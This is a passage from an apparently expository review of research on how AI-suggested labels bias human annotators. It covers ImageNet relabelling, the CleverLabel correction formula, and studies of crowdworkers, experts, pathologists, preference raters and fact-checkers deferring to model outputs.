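Each extra point of accuracy on the official labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the stronger half, so recent progress had been smaller than it looked. Two classifiers, BiT-L and NoisyStudent-L2, also matched the raters' judgements better than the official labels did. BiT-L was one of the six models that proposed labels, so raters who deferred to suggestions would have favoured it. NoisyStudent-L2 wasn't one of the six and scored just as well, but it could have benefited too, because strong classifiers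 often make the same guess.

Most photographs of desktop computers also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so several labels are correct. A classifier that picked one of them at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but NoisyStudent-L2 matched it 71% of the time. It had learned which correct label was likely to have been the search query used to find the image. Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting such biases.

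After the relabelling, labels for similar animal species were about as good as before, because comparing eight names doesn't help a rater who can't tell the animals apart. The relabelling also kept the official label wherever six models agreed with it, which left some errors in place because models trained on ImageNet can repeat its systematic mistakes.

Later projects have shown annotators more suggestions. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel 625 classes with 20 model predictions beside each photograph. They accept that this could introduce bias, but report that it prevented many omissions. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, scored 0.1 points lower on the new labels, while GPT-4o gained 6.0 points and PaliGemma 2, a weaker language model that accepts images, gained 10.8. The gains come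 partly from better labels and partly from the scoring, which counts any answer as right on the 4.3% of photographs that contain none of the classes and so helps a weak model most.

Annotators re-examined photographs where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, seeing the competing labels but not their sources. In about half of the cases that Kisel and colleagues report, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own. Hiding the source should reduce deference to a model's reputation. But without planted errors, there is no way to tell how often the annotators had found a real mistake and how often they had accepted a plausible name.

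Volkov and colleagues extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong and a third of the photographs needed more than one label. Their annotators also saw model predictions, which the researchers list as a possible source of bias.

### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

If a suggestion raises a label's share of the votes by a predictable amount, a project can keep the suggestion and correct the votes afterwards. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) proposes CleverLabel, a method that does this for images with several annotators each. In the paper's comparison of four image collections, showing a proposed class raised its average share of the votes by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points.

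Let P be the share of annotators who would choose the proposed class unaided, and A the share who choose it when they see the proposal. CleverLabel assumes that

A = δ + (c − δ)P

Here δ is the acceptance offset, the share who would accept a proposal that nobody would have chosen unaided. The ceiling c is 0.99, because somebody occasionally rejects even an obvious label. With a ceiling of 1, this would be the model of unexamined acceptance, with δ in place of a. Solving for P gives the correction:

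P = (A − δ) / (c − δ)

CleverLabel sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. It then divides the remaining share among the other classes in proportion to the votes they got from people who rejected the proposal. An optional step blends in the mix-ups typical of each class, which helps most when an image has few votes.

Suppose 11 annotators see an object with the proposed label "cup". Eight accept it, two choose "bowl" and one chooses "bottle". With δ at 0.3, the corrected share for "cup" is (0.727 − 0.3) / (0.99 − 0.3), or 0.62. The other 0.38 is split two to one between "bowl" and "bottle", so "bowl" rises from 0.18 to 0.25 and "bottle" from 0.09 to 0.13. "Cup" is still the most likely label, but less certain than before the correction.

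δ is hard to estimate. Schmarje and colleagues took 20 images from each collection and, for each image, proposed a class that between 20% and 40% of unaided annotators had chosen. One of the researchers labelled the images, and the team estimated δ from the acceptance rate. The estimates were consistently too low, probably because the researcher knew that the proposals were unlikely, so the team multiplied the estimates by 1.3. Proposing classes that nobody had chosen worked even worse, because the researcher rejected almost all of them.

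In the comparison with ordinary annotators, δ ranged from about 10% to 58% across the four collections. Schmarje and colleagues used 10% for most corrections, reasoning that a real project couldn't estimate δ precisely. This cautious setting removed between a fifth and two-thirds of the increase. In their large benchmark tests, they simulated the biased votes with the same formula that the correction reverses, so those tests are less informative about human bias. With real votes, corrected labels were often slightly worse than the same number of unaided ones, though annotators can produce more of them in the same time.

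### Cups, cars and twice the time

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, used CleverLabel when they relabelled COCO, Pascal VOC, Cityscapes and KITTI, four collections that developers use to test object detectors. Annotators drew a box around each object, and at least 11 people then said whether it belonged to a proposed class or chose another. To measure the bias, 11 annotators labelled 1,000 objects from each collection without a proposal. For COCO they did this separately for each of 11 groups of classes.

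| Objects | Share choosing the proposed class, no proposal shown | Proposal shown | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen | 73.4% | 90.2% | 80.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| COCO, indoor | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

The proposal mattered most for kitchen objects, where a cup can look much like a bowl. It made no such difference for KITTI's street scenes. The correction removed more than half of the bias for kitchen objects and Pascal VOC, but almost none for Cityscapes. For COCO's indoor objects, it moved the share slightly in the wrong direction.

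For kitchen objects, the correction cut the average bias by 57% but brought the votes on individual objects only 9% closer to the unaided votes. Some of the remaining distance is due to chance, since two groups of 11 people would differ even if neither saw a proposal.

Penquitt and colleagues chose δ by trying many values and keeping the one that brought the corrected votes closest to the unaided ones. They also skipped the correction when the proposed class had less than a set share of the votes, since annotators had already shown that they doubted it. If only four of the 11 had accepted "cup", the formula would cut its share from 0.36 to 0.09. With the threshold of 0.5 used for Cityscapes, the share would stay at 0.36.

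A simpler method, CleverLabel Lite, worked best for kitchen objects and Pascal VOC. It multiplies the proposed class's share by a fixed factor, then rescales all the shares to add up to one. With the kitchen factor of 0.3, eight votes out of 11 for "cup" become a share of 0.44, compared with 0.62 in the earlier example. The corrected share depends heavily on how a project assumes the bias works.

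Labelling took about twice as long without a proposal. With a proposal, answers averaged 1.7 to 2.3 seconds each, and 11 answers took 17 to 21 seconds. At those speeds, collecting the first 11 votes on every object without proposals would have added roughly 1,200 hours to a project with a budget of 5,000 hours. Schmarje and colleagues recommend avoiding proposals if bias is unacceptable and proposals speed up annotation by less than a factor of about three. By that rule, a project with these timings should label without proposals unless it can tolerate some bias.

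The task without proposals also shuffled the classes, to keep annotators from repeating the same answer out of habit. Some of the difference in votes and time between the two tasks may come from the shuffling. If so, subtracting the whole difference corrects for the shuffling as well as the proposal.

### When subtraction fails

CleverLabel's formula can't correct for bias when only one annotator sees a proposal, because the acceptance share is then either 0 or 1, and the formula leaves both values unchanged. For the same reason, it doesn't correct unanimous votes, however strong the bias. If 80% of people would choose a class unaided and δ is 0.3, 11 annotators would all accept the proposal on about 17% of such images, compared with 9% if they worked unaided. Schmarje and colleagues found that subtracting the bias helped mainly with 20 or more votes per image.

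Using the same δ for every image causes other errors, because people may accept almost any label for a blurred photograph and very few for a clear one. Suppose δ is really 0.6 for a blurred object and only 20% of people would have chosen the proposed class. About 68% will accept it, and correcting with an average δ of 0.3 still gives it about 55%, a majority, even though most people would have chosen another class. The method also assumes that people who reject a proposal choose among the other classes as everyone else would have done. If they are the more careful annotators, their choices are a poor guide to what the others would have chosen.

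Even a perfect correction recovers only what people would have said unaided. That may be what a project needs when a cup looks like a bowl. But with the snake, a correct proposal could have given annotators knowledge they lacked, and removing its influence would bring back their mistake.

This kind of correction can't be applied to ImageNet's original votes. The formula moves votes from the official label to other classes, but a worker who left a box empty didn't name another class.

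## Crowdworkers shown a language model's suggested labels

It can be hard to settle whether a remark about vaccines expresses mistrust or only worry, so researchers often ask several crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and keep the label most of them choose. Some teams now also show the workers a label suggested by a language model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses recorded in advance, that tested how these suggestions affect the workers' labels.

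The texts came from small-group conversations in New York in 2022 about vaccine decisions and community support during the pandemic. Community workers had written a codebook, a list of 20 themes to look for, such as "Family & Friends" as a reason to get vaccinated or "Mistrust or Skepticism" as a reason not to. Crowdworkers from Prolific each read about 20 quotes, averaging about 600 characters, and ticked every theme that applied. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes. A theme counted as a reference label if at least three of the five chose it.

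A control group saw only the quote and the themes. A second group also saw "Suggested tags:" after the quote, followed by the themes GPT-4 had picked. For a third group the line read "Suggested tags from AI:", and a fourth saw GPT-4's themes highlighted among the answer options. Each annotator took part in only one condition. The researchers repeated the "Suggested tags:" condition twice, once with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and once with GPT-4 on conversations from Boston, which had 41 themes. Schroeder and colleagues report 410 annotators across all of these in the full paper, but 350 in the abstract for the 2025 conference.

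### What the overlap measures

The main result is the share of the model's suggested themes that enough workers also chose.

| Votes needed | Control group, overlap with GPT-4 | Groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions | Group that saw Llama's suggestions, overlap with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The overlap differs from inter-annotator agreement. Five workers who all reject a suggested theme, or all choose a theme that GPT-4 didn't suggest, agree completely but add nothing to the overlap. A suggested theme with three votes counts in full in the first row, even though the workers are split as evenly as five people can be. The last row comes closest to measuring agreement because it includes only themes that all five workers chose. Overlap in that row was highest when the interface highlighted the suggestions.

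The model of unexamined acceptance fits these figures fairly well. Some themes are more obvious than others, and a beta distribution fitted to the control group's three figures can represent that variation. If workers accept half of the suggested themes without examining them and otherwise choose as the control group did, the predicted overlaps are 81%, 55% and 24%. If they accept 60% this way, the predicted overlaps are 89%, 66% and 31%. Unanimous acceptance was a little more common than the model predicts, perhaps because almost everyone found a few of the suggestions convincing. As with the parser drafts, we can't tell from the fit whether workers skipped the judgement or found the suggestions plausible.

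Workers found the tags about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the tags came from an AI. In the emissions-table experiment, people who liked AI more accepted more of its errors, so this information could have made the tags seem more helpful to enthusiastic workers and less helpful to wary ones, leaving the average unchanged.

### The model's score and the rare theme

Researchers often use crowd labels to score a model, and the usual measure for themes is F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that the reference also contains, with recall, the share of the reference labels that the model found:

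F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an unaided crowd gives a theme to 10 quotes and a model gives it to 15, with 6 quotes in common. Measured against the crowd's labels, the model has a precision of 0.40, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.48. A second crowd, shown the model's labels, gives the theme to the same 10 quotes and accepts six more of the model's. The crowd's total is now 16, with 12 in common, so precision is 0.80, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.77. The model's F1 has risen by 29 points although its labels haven't changed, and the theme is 60% more common in the crowd's labels.

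Schroeder and colleagues found a rise of about this size. GPT-4's F1, averaged over the 20 themes, was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as a list. For Llama the figures were 0.44 and 0.79. The scores of the two parsers in the treebank experiment rose far less when measured against labels based on their own drafts, but the parsers already matched the human labels much better.

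The rise differed greatly between themes. GPT-4's score for "Health Education & Support" went from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score for discussion of life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81. Its score for reflections on the conversation itself reached only 0.40 with suggestions, so workers weren't simply copying the list. Some themes had only four or five reference labels, which makes their scores unreliable.

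One possible motive for getting vaccinated was "Basing decisions on data". In the control group, the majority found it in 4 quotes, fewer than for any other personal motive. Among annotators shown GPT-4's suggestions, the majority found it in 19, and it tied for second place with wanting life to get back to normal. A health department that used the labels made with GPT-4's suggestions could decide to publish more statistics, but the control group's labels would give it little reason to.

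When a majority vote sets the reference label, a suggestion can change the reference labels more than it changes individual votes. If 35% of workers would choose a theme unaided, it wins at least three of five votes about 24% of the time. If a suggestion raises that share to 55%, the theme wins about 59% of the time.

### More confidence, but no more speed

Workers took longer when they saw suggestions. They spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote in the control group, 66 with GPT-4's themes highlighted, 78 or 79 with its themes in a list, and 91 with Llama's. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate them after each quote, which may account for the extra time.

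Workers with suggestions nevertheless said they understood the task and the community better and felt more confident in their answers. The suggestions may have taught them how to apply the codebook. Seeing one's answer already on the screen is also reassuring, whether or not the answer is right.

Each worker also answered two check questions, and the failure rate of 11.6% didn't differ significantly between conditions. Schroeder and colleagues take this as basic assurance that workers still understood the task. It is weak evidence about deference, though, because the researchers had chosen checks on which nearly everyone agreed in an earlier trial. A worker could pass them and still accept GPT-4's opinion on every quote that was hard to judge.

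### Policy experts and repeat annotators

Four policy experts also agreed more with a model, on average, when they saw its suggestions, although experts have more stake in the result than crowdworkers and know the subject better. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), they assigned 20 topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert coded one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions, and every interview was coded once in each way. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. In one interview, it was 0.37 for the expert who worked alone and 0.84 for the one who saw the suggestions.

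| GPT-4 on the interviews | Scored against unaided experts | Scored against experts who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 44.0% | 71.4% |
| Recall | 57.7% | 79.5% |
| F1, calculated from these averages | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The inflation is almost as large as it was with crowdworkers. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts got much faster. The three experts whose times the researchers counted went from 96 to 225 words a minute, perhaps because highlighting topics saves more searching in an hour-long interview than in a short quote.

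In an earlier stage of the study, the experts drew up the list of topics. Two of them started from 22 topics that GPT-4 had proposed, and mostly merged or deleted these until they had 12. The two who started from nothing ended with 27. All four then settled on a final list of 20, including five that GPT-4 had missed. One of those five was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though it took up only about 6% of the material. Each expert had read a different interview, so the suggestions don't explain the whole gap between 12 and 27. Still, missing topics are harder to catch than bad ones when checking a suggested list, because nothing on the screen prompts the checker to add them.

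Choi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anchored and biased the experts. Their data show that the suggestions changed the labels, but not whether they made the labels worse, because the study had no reference labels apart from the experts' own.

With only four experts, personal coding habits could also distort the comparison. Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, had the same people annotate social media comments about housing in two rounds, first alone and then by correcting a language model's labels. The annotators recorded how much worry each comment expressed, which factors affected affordability, and what the writer thought made matters better or worse. In the second round, they agreed much more, and the frequencies and combinations of the labels both changed significantly.

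The model's own labels showed no similar shift between the rounds, so a change in what the comments were about probably doesn't explain the convergence. Practice is harder to rule out, because everyone worked unaided first and annotators may agree more after a round of experience. Francis and colleagues describe the convergence as an erosion of human subjectivity. That description is fair if annotators had disagreed because they held different opinions, but less so if they had disagreed because they were skimming.

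Suggestions sometimes widen the range of labels annotators use. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) studied annotation with FrameNet, a large catalogue of the types of situation that words evoke. Annotators who corrected a model's draft used a wider variety of these types than annotators who worked alone. When there are too many categories to remember, a suggestion may remind people of ones they would have overlooked.

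Higher agreement does not always come with a shift in content. In the pilot study *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, by Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 18 people marked where events in a video began and ended and labelled them, for example as normal or abnormal. AI drafts cut the average time by 23% and made the annotators more consistent with each other, but their work matched a human consensus about equally well with and without drafts. The drafts seem mainly to have standardised when events began and ended, and a difference of a second there may not matter.

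### Tweets on which suggestions helped

The most encouraging result comes from *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), by a different team from the one behind the emissions experiment. Twenty-one social science students decided whether German tweets supported government measures against the virus, opposed them, mentioned them neutrally or had nothing to do with them. Four researchers had already labelled 200 tweets and settled their disagreements, and these labels were used to train a German version of the language model BERT. Sixty of the 200 tweets were mixed into the students' work as a test.

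| Group of seven students | Accuracy on the test tweets | Kappa between students |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 71% | 0.48 |
| Suggestions from a fixed model | 91% | 0.78 |
| Suggestions from a model retrained on each student's labels | 83% | 0.65 |

Here accuracy rose along with agreement, but the model had been trained on the same 200 tweets used for the test. In the second group, its suggestions were right for 97% of the test tweets, so a student who accepted them all would have scored 97%. On tweets held out of its training, the model was right only 68% of the time. One student in the third group did accept almost every suggestion, spending less than a second per tweet, and the researchers removed those labels. On the test tweets, that strategy would have scored about 94%, higher than any group's average.

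Students were 71% accurate without suggestions and 91% accurate with the test suggestions, 97% of which were correct. This implies that they accepted about 77% of those suggestions unexamined. If they had deferred as often on new tweets, where the model was right about 68% of the time, their accuracy would have been about 69%, slightly worse than without suggestions.

They probably deferred less on the new tweets. The second group rejected 27% or 28% of suggestions in each round. If these figures cover all 100 tweets in a round, 30 of them test tweets, a perfect reviewer would have rejected about 23% (0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 32%). Many of the rejections look sensible. For example, the model labeled a tweet about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip as a comment on government policy, probably because it contained the word "measures". Beck, Lee and colleagues conclude that students stayed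 critical, and the rejection rate is evidence against a general habit of accepting suggestions. But they had no expert labels for the new tweets, so nobody knows how many of the rejections were right.

The four researchers, who had written the guidelines, reached a kappa of only 0.54 on these tweets before discussing them, while students with suggestions reached 0.78. The students are unlikely to have understood the task better than the people who designed it, so much of their agreement must have come from seeing the same suggestions.

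The quality of the suggestions on the test tweets and the choice of reference are the likely reasons this study looks so much better than the one on community themes. The German students were scored against expert labels that the model had learned to reproduce, so moving towards the model raised their accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues compared the assisted workers with an unaided crowd, so any movement towards GPT-4 took them away from the reference. The same behaviour could therefore have produced both results. Subjectivity doesn't explain the difference, since the tweets divided even the experts, and neither does expertise, since the policy experts moved towards GPT-4 about as far as the crowdworkers did.

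### Could the model have been right?

Perhaps GPT-4 was right about the community themes and the control group was wrong. Its members spent less than a minute on a quote with 20 possible themes, which makes it easy to miss one. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, people who worked through large batches missed labels that a language model caught, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who says "This doesn't look vegetarian!" If the control group overlooked themes in the same way, some of the 15 extra quotes assigned to the theme of basing decisions on data may belong there.

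Five people are a small sample for finding out how readers in general would interpret a quote. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) identify conditions under which a language model estimates a group's collective view better than human annotators do, and limits beyond which human judgement remains essential. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better (F1 of 0.62) than either matched the control group. This could mean that both models identified what the workers missed, or equally that similar training led both to the same misreading. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may interpret a theme such as "Health Education & Support" differently from the workers, in which case its suggestions replace the workers' definition with its own.

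The annotations released by Schroeder and colleagues could help show whether Llama's suggestions helped workers see what was really in the quotes or whether workers mostly deferred to them. If the suggestions helped, GPT-4 should score nearly as well against labels from workers who saw Llama's suggestions as it does against labels from workers who saw its own (about 0.79). If workers mostly deferred, GPT-4's score against the Llama-assisted labels should be much lower, because the two models often disagree. A second unaided crowd would also help, because its F1 against the first would show how much of GPT-4's low score came from the noise in five people's votes.

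The community workers who wrote the themes could provide stronger evidence, because they know the codebook and the community and have already labelled quotes from the conversations. They could judge the disputed quotes without knowing which group had assigned each label, as the judges did in the treebank experiment. If they found data-based reasoning in most of the 15 extra quotes, the suggestions would have helped crowdworkers notice reasoning that would otherwise be missed, whereas finding it in only a few would mean the suggestions had led crowdworkers to label a motive that the community rarely expressed.

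Such a panel can't settle every case, because some projects collect several labels per item to learn how differently people read it, for example when deciding what counts as hate speech. In these projects, suggested labels destroy information about those differences, even if each suggestion is defensible.

### Pathologists and knee X-rays

Medical studies can check annotators' answers against more independent references. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The correct percentages came from existing annotations of the individual cells. Overall, the experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold used for genetic testing.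 In about 7% of the aided judgements, an expert who had been on the correct side when working alone moved to the wrong side when the AI was also wrong.

Some of those reversals might have happened anyway, since people don't make identical estimates two weeks apart. In the final judgements, the AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier one. Rosbach and colleagues count this as anchoring, but giving equal weight to two independent, equally good estimates is also sensible. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, so expertise may offer some protection after all, at least where the expert can judge the answer by eye.

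The choice of reference labels mattered more in an experiment by Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. Fifty-one high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an image classifier trained on labels from a public collection. The students' scores rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help when measured against labels from the same collection. Three radiology doctors then graded the X-rays without seeing those labels or the classifier's answers, and their panel found 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, the students' scores against the panel's labels rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

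Most of the apparent benefit had come from the uncertain images. Baltay and colleagues compared the students' answers immediately before and after they saw the classifier's, and found a gain of 7.7 points on those 23 images and 2.5 on the rest, both measured against the old labels. Where the doctors saw no clear answer, the classifier had steered students towards the collection's way of labelling, and their answers were then scored as correct against the collection's labels. The doctors' grades are also open to doubt. Their kappa on the five-grade scale was only 0.18 before they discussed the images, and Baltay and colleagues treat the panel as a competing reference, not as a proven improvement on the old one.

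## Preference and fact-checking raters who see an AI's judgement

Unlike the doctors who graded the knee X-rays, people who compare two chatbot replies usually have no right answer to debate, because they are asked which reply they think is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A suggestion that sways the raters can therefore change how the chatbot behaves, and there is no reference label that would reveal the change.

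*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical collection of preference ratings. Raters saw a prompt with two replies and scored each on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. They then said which reply was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both replies but couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. Most pairs had three to five independent raters.

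This is production labelling because the screen shows no proposed answer, but the scores raters have just entered could anchor their final choice. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the preference at 0.90, but raters still consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

A project can show raters a model's judgement by listing the replies in the order the model ranked them, printing its critique beside each one, or filling in the scores for the rater to correct. A second rater may see the first rater's choice, as in the Inspect action in *JABER*. A project can also show a model's verdict after the rater has voted.

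Agreement figures would be a poor measure of the effect of any of these. Wang and colleagues' raw data had a kappa of 0.489. They kept the three most similar ratings of each pair, then dropped pairs whose ratings were still far apart or averaged about zero, which raised kappa to 0.878. Much of that rise comes from the selection, because deleting ratings that disagree raises agreement whatever the quality of the rest. If raters had seen a suggestion, the same filter would have favoured pairs on which the suggestion had swayed everyone.

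### Which reply comes first

The layout of a comparison can favour one reply even when raters see no suggestion. Wang and colleagues' raters preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Most of the gap came from pairs where raters thought one reply was only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second replies, or that the reply read last may have made a stronger impression. The second reply also got the higher helpfulness score more often, but this doesn't separate the two explanations, because raters could see both replies when scoring them.

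Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran a better test of position bias. They asked 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of replies in two formats at different times, comparing the replies in one format and scoring each reply on its own in the other. In the comparisons, the annotators preferred the first reply 43% of the time and the second 37%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that this gap reflects quality rather than position, because the replies that came first also did better when scored on their own, with 23% of their ratings at the top of the scale against 16% for the others.

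Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, report that people chose the second reply almost exactly half the time. This figure does not measure human position bias, because the researchers took existing human choices and then randomly decided which reply to call the second. The share would have been about half even if every rater had always picked the reply on the left. It is still a fair baseline for the paper's AI judges, which read the replies in the new order. All three leaned towards the second reply, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time.

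A cleaner test for position bias shows people each pair in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes this design, with 15 pairs and 15 reversed copies for each instruction. Someone who guesses will pick the first position both times on a quarter of the pairs and the second position both times on another quarter, so the evidence of bias is the difference between those two shares rather than the size of either.

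Randomising positions stops the bias from favouring one model. Suppose raters automatically choose the first reply on 10% of pairs, and otherwise prefer a new model's reply to the old one's 60% of the time. The new model wins 64% of comparisons if it always comes first (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) and 54% if it always comes second. With random positions it wins 59%, slightly below 60% because the automatic choices split evenly between the models. About 5% of the labels are still wrong, but these errors no longer bias a reward model in one direction.

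Shuffling the replies can't remove the effect of a suggestion, because a note saying that the new model's reply is better moves with that reply and favours the model in either position. The researchers would have to randomise which reply the suggestion favours. The 2023 bias benchmark did this by attaching a sentence about majority opinion to one reply in the original pair and to the other reply in its copy.

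The order of the items also matters, as it does in surveys. In the hate-speech experiment that *Annotation Sensitivity* cites, annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when asked about it first and in 39.3% when asked about it second. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they gave texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective ones. This is a contrast effect, since anchoring would have raised those scores.

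Each Estonian annotator saw the texts in a different random order, which may have added to their disagreement. A single fixed order would have hidden the effect of order, because it would have pushed everyone's scores the same way. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, describes a compromise. It shuffled the position of the two models in every comparison, but shuffled the sequence of 200 comparisons only once for each group of raters. It also discarded the work of raters who chose the same side almost every time.

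### Asking only the people who disagree

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human raters. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six chatbots, and so did GPT-4. On the first part of each question, excluding comparisons that either rater called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

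The raters voted before they saw GPT-4's opinion. If their vote differed from GPT-4's, the screen showed GPT-4's choice and reasoning under the words "Here is a judgment that disagrees with your choice. Is it reasonable?" Raters could call the judgement reasonable and keep their vote, call it reasonable and change their vote, or call it wrong. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases, made up of 34% where they were willing to change their vote and 41% where they kept it.

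Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 may help people judge better. But people who had agreed with GPT-4 never saw an opposing judgement, so votes could move towards GPT-4 and never away from it. If 34% of the 15% who disagreed had adopted its choice, agreement would have risen to about 90%:

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.34 = 0.901

An individual rater matched the majority of human raters at the same rate, which Zheng and colleagues treat as the highest agreement any judge could reach. Agreement would have risen whether the changed votes were better or worse than the originals.

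A fair test would also have shown the people who agreed with GPT-4 an argument for the other reply. If a share x of them had changed their minds, agreement would have been:

0.85(1 − x) + 0.15 × 0.34

This equals the original 85% when x is 0.06, so 6% of the people who agreed would have been enough to cancel the whole gain.

GPT-4 can argue for opposing verdicts on the same pair of answers. When Zheng and colleagues gave it two similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdicts were inconsistent for 35% of pairs. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, it called whichever answer came first the more detailed one and gave plausible reasons both times. A rater would have been right to find either explanation reasonable, but that wouldn't have made the verdict correct.

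Some people would have changed their votes without any argument. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators reversed their preference outright on 12% of pairs when they judged the same replies in a different format. Asking someone to reconsider also hints that the first answer was wrong, and clicking two of the three buttons meant accepting that GPT-4's judgement was reasonable. A control group that saw only "Do you want to change your vote?" would have shown how much of the 34% was due to GPT-4's reasons.

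Zheng and colleagues don't say whether their published agreement figures use the original votes or the changed ones, even in the appendix that describes the buttons. It makes a large difference. If the 85% already included the changed votes, and people changed them at the same rate in this subset, the original agreement was only about 77%:

(0.85 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.773

The published figures probably don't depend on this. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compared chatbots without seeing GPT-4's verdicts, GPT-4 matched 87% of the votes that weren't ties. The two sites used different questions and models, but the Arena result makes an agreement rate of about 85% believable for raters who don't see GPT-4's verdicts.

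The gap between 85% and 81% also does not show that GPT-4 was a better judge than a person. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Any judge that tends to side with the majority will match individuals more often than those individuals match each other.

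### Fact-checkers with different kinds of help

Factual claims allow a stronger test because researchers can look up whether a sentence is true. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) collected 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference labels, with three judging each sentence. The researchers then compared ordinary raters from Prolific with a fact-checking model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

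The model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual raters on 75.1% and a majority vote of raters on 80.6%.

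On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident (0.62 or lower), the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the model's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. The improvement is small because the raters decided only about 15% of the sentences. It may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

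Jain and colleagues then tried to help the raters with those 280 sentences. One group worked without assistance, and nine others each saw a different form of it. The groups averaged 72 people, and nobody was in more than one. Eight forms showed some part of the model's output: search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The ninth showed two arguments side by side, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not.

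| What raters saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No detectable change | No detectable change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% (calculated) | 69.8% |
| Two opposing arguments | No detectable change | No detectable change | 64.9% |

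The experiment in the fourth row gives the clearest evidence so far of over-reliance on AI suggestions, because it had an unaided comparison group, which the emissions-table experiment lacked. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did much better than unaided raters where the model was right and much worse where it was wrong. The 45% can be calculated from the other two figures in the row and the model's accuracy of 60.5%. Raters also did worse where the model was wrong if they saw the confidence score as well as the reasoning and verdict, or only the verdict and confidence score. Showing the verdict alone had no clear effect of this kind.

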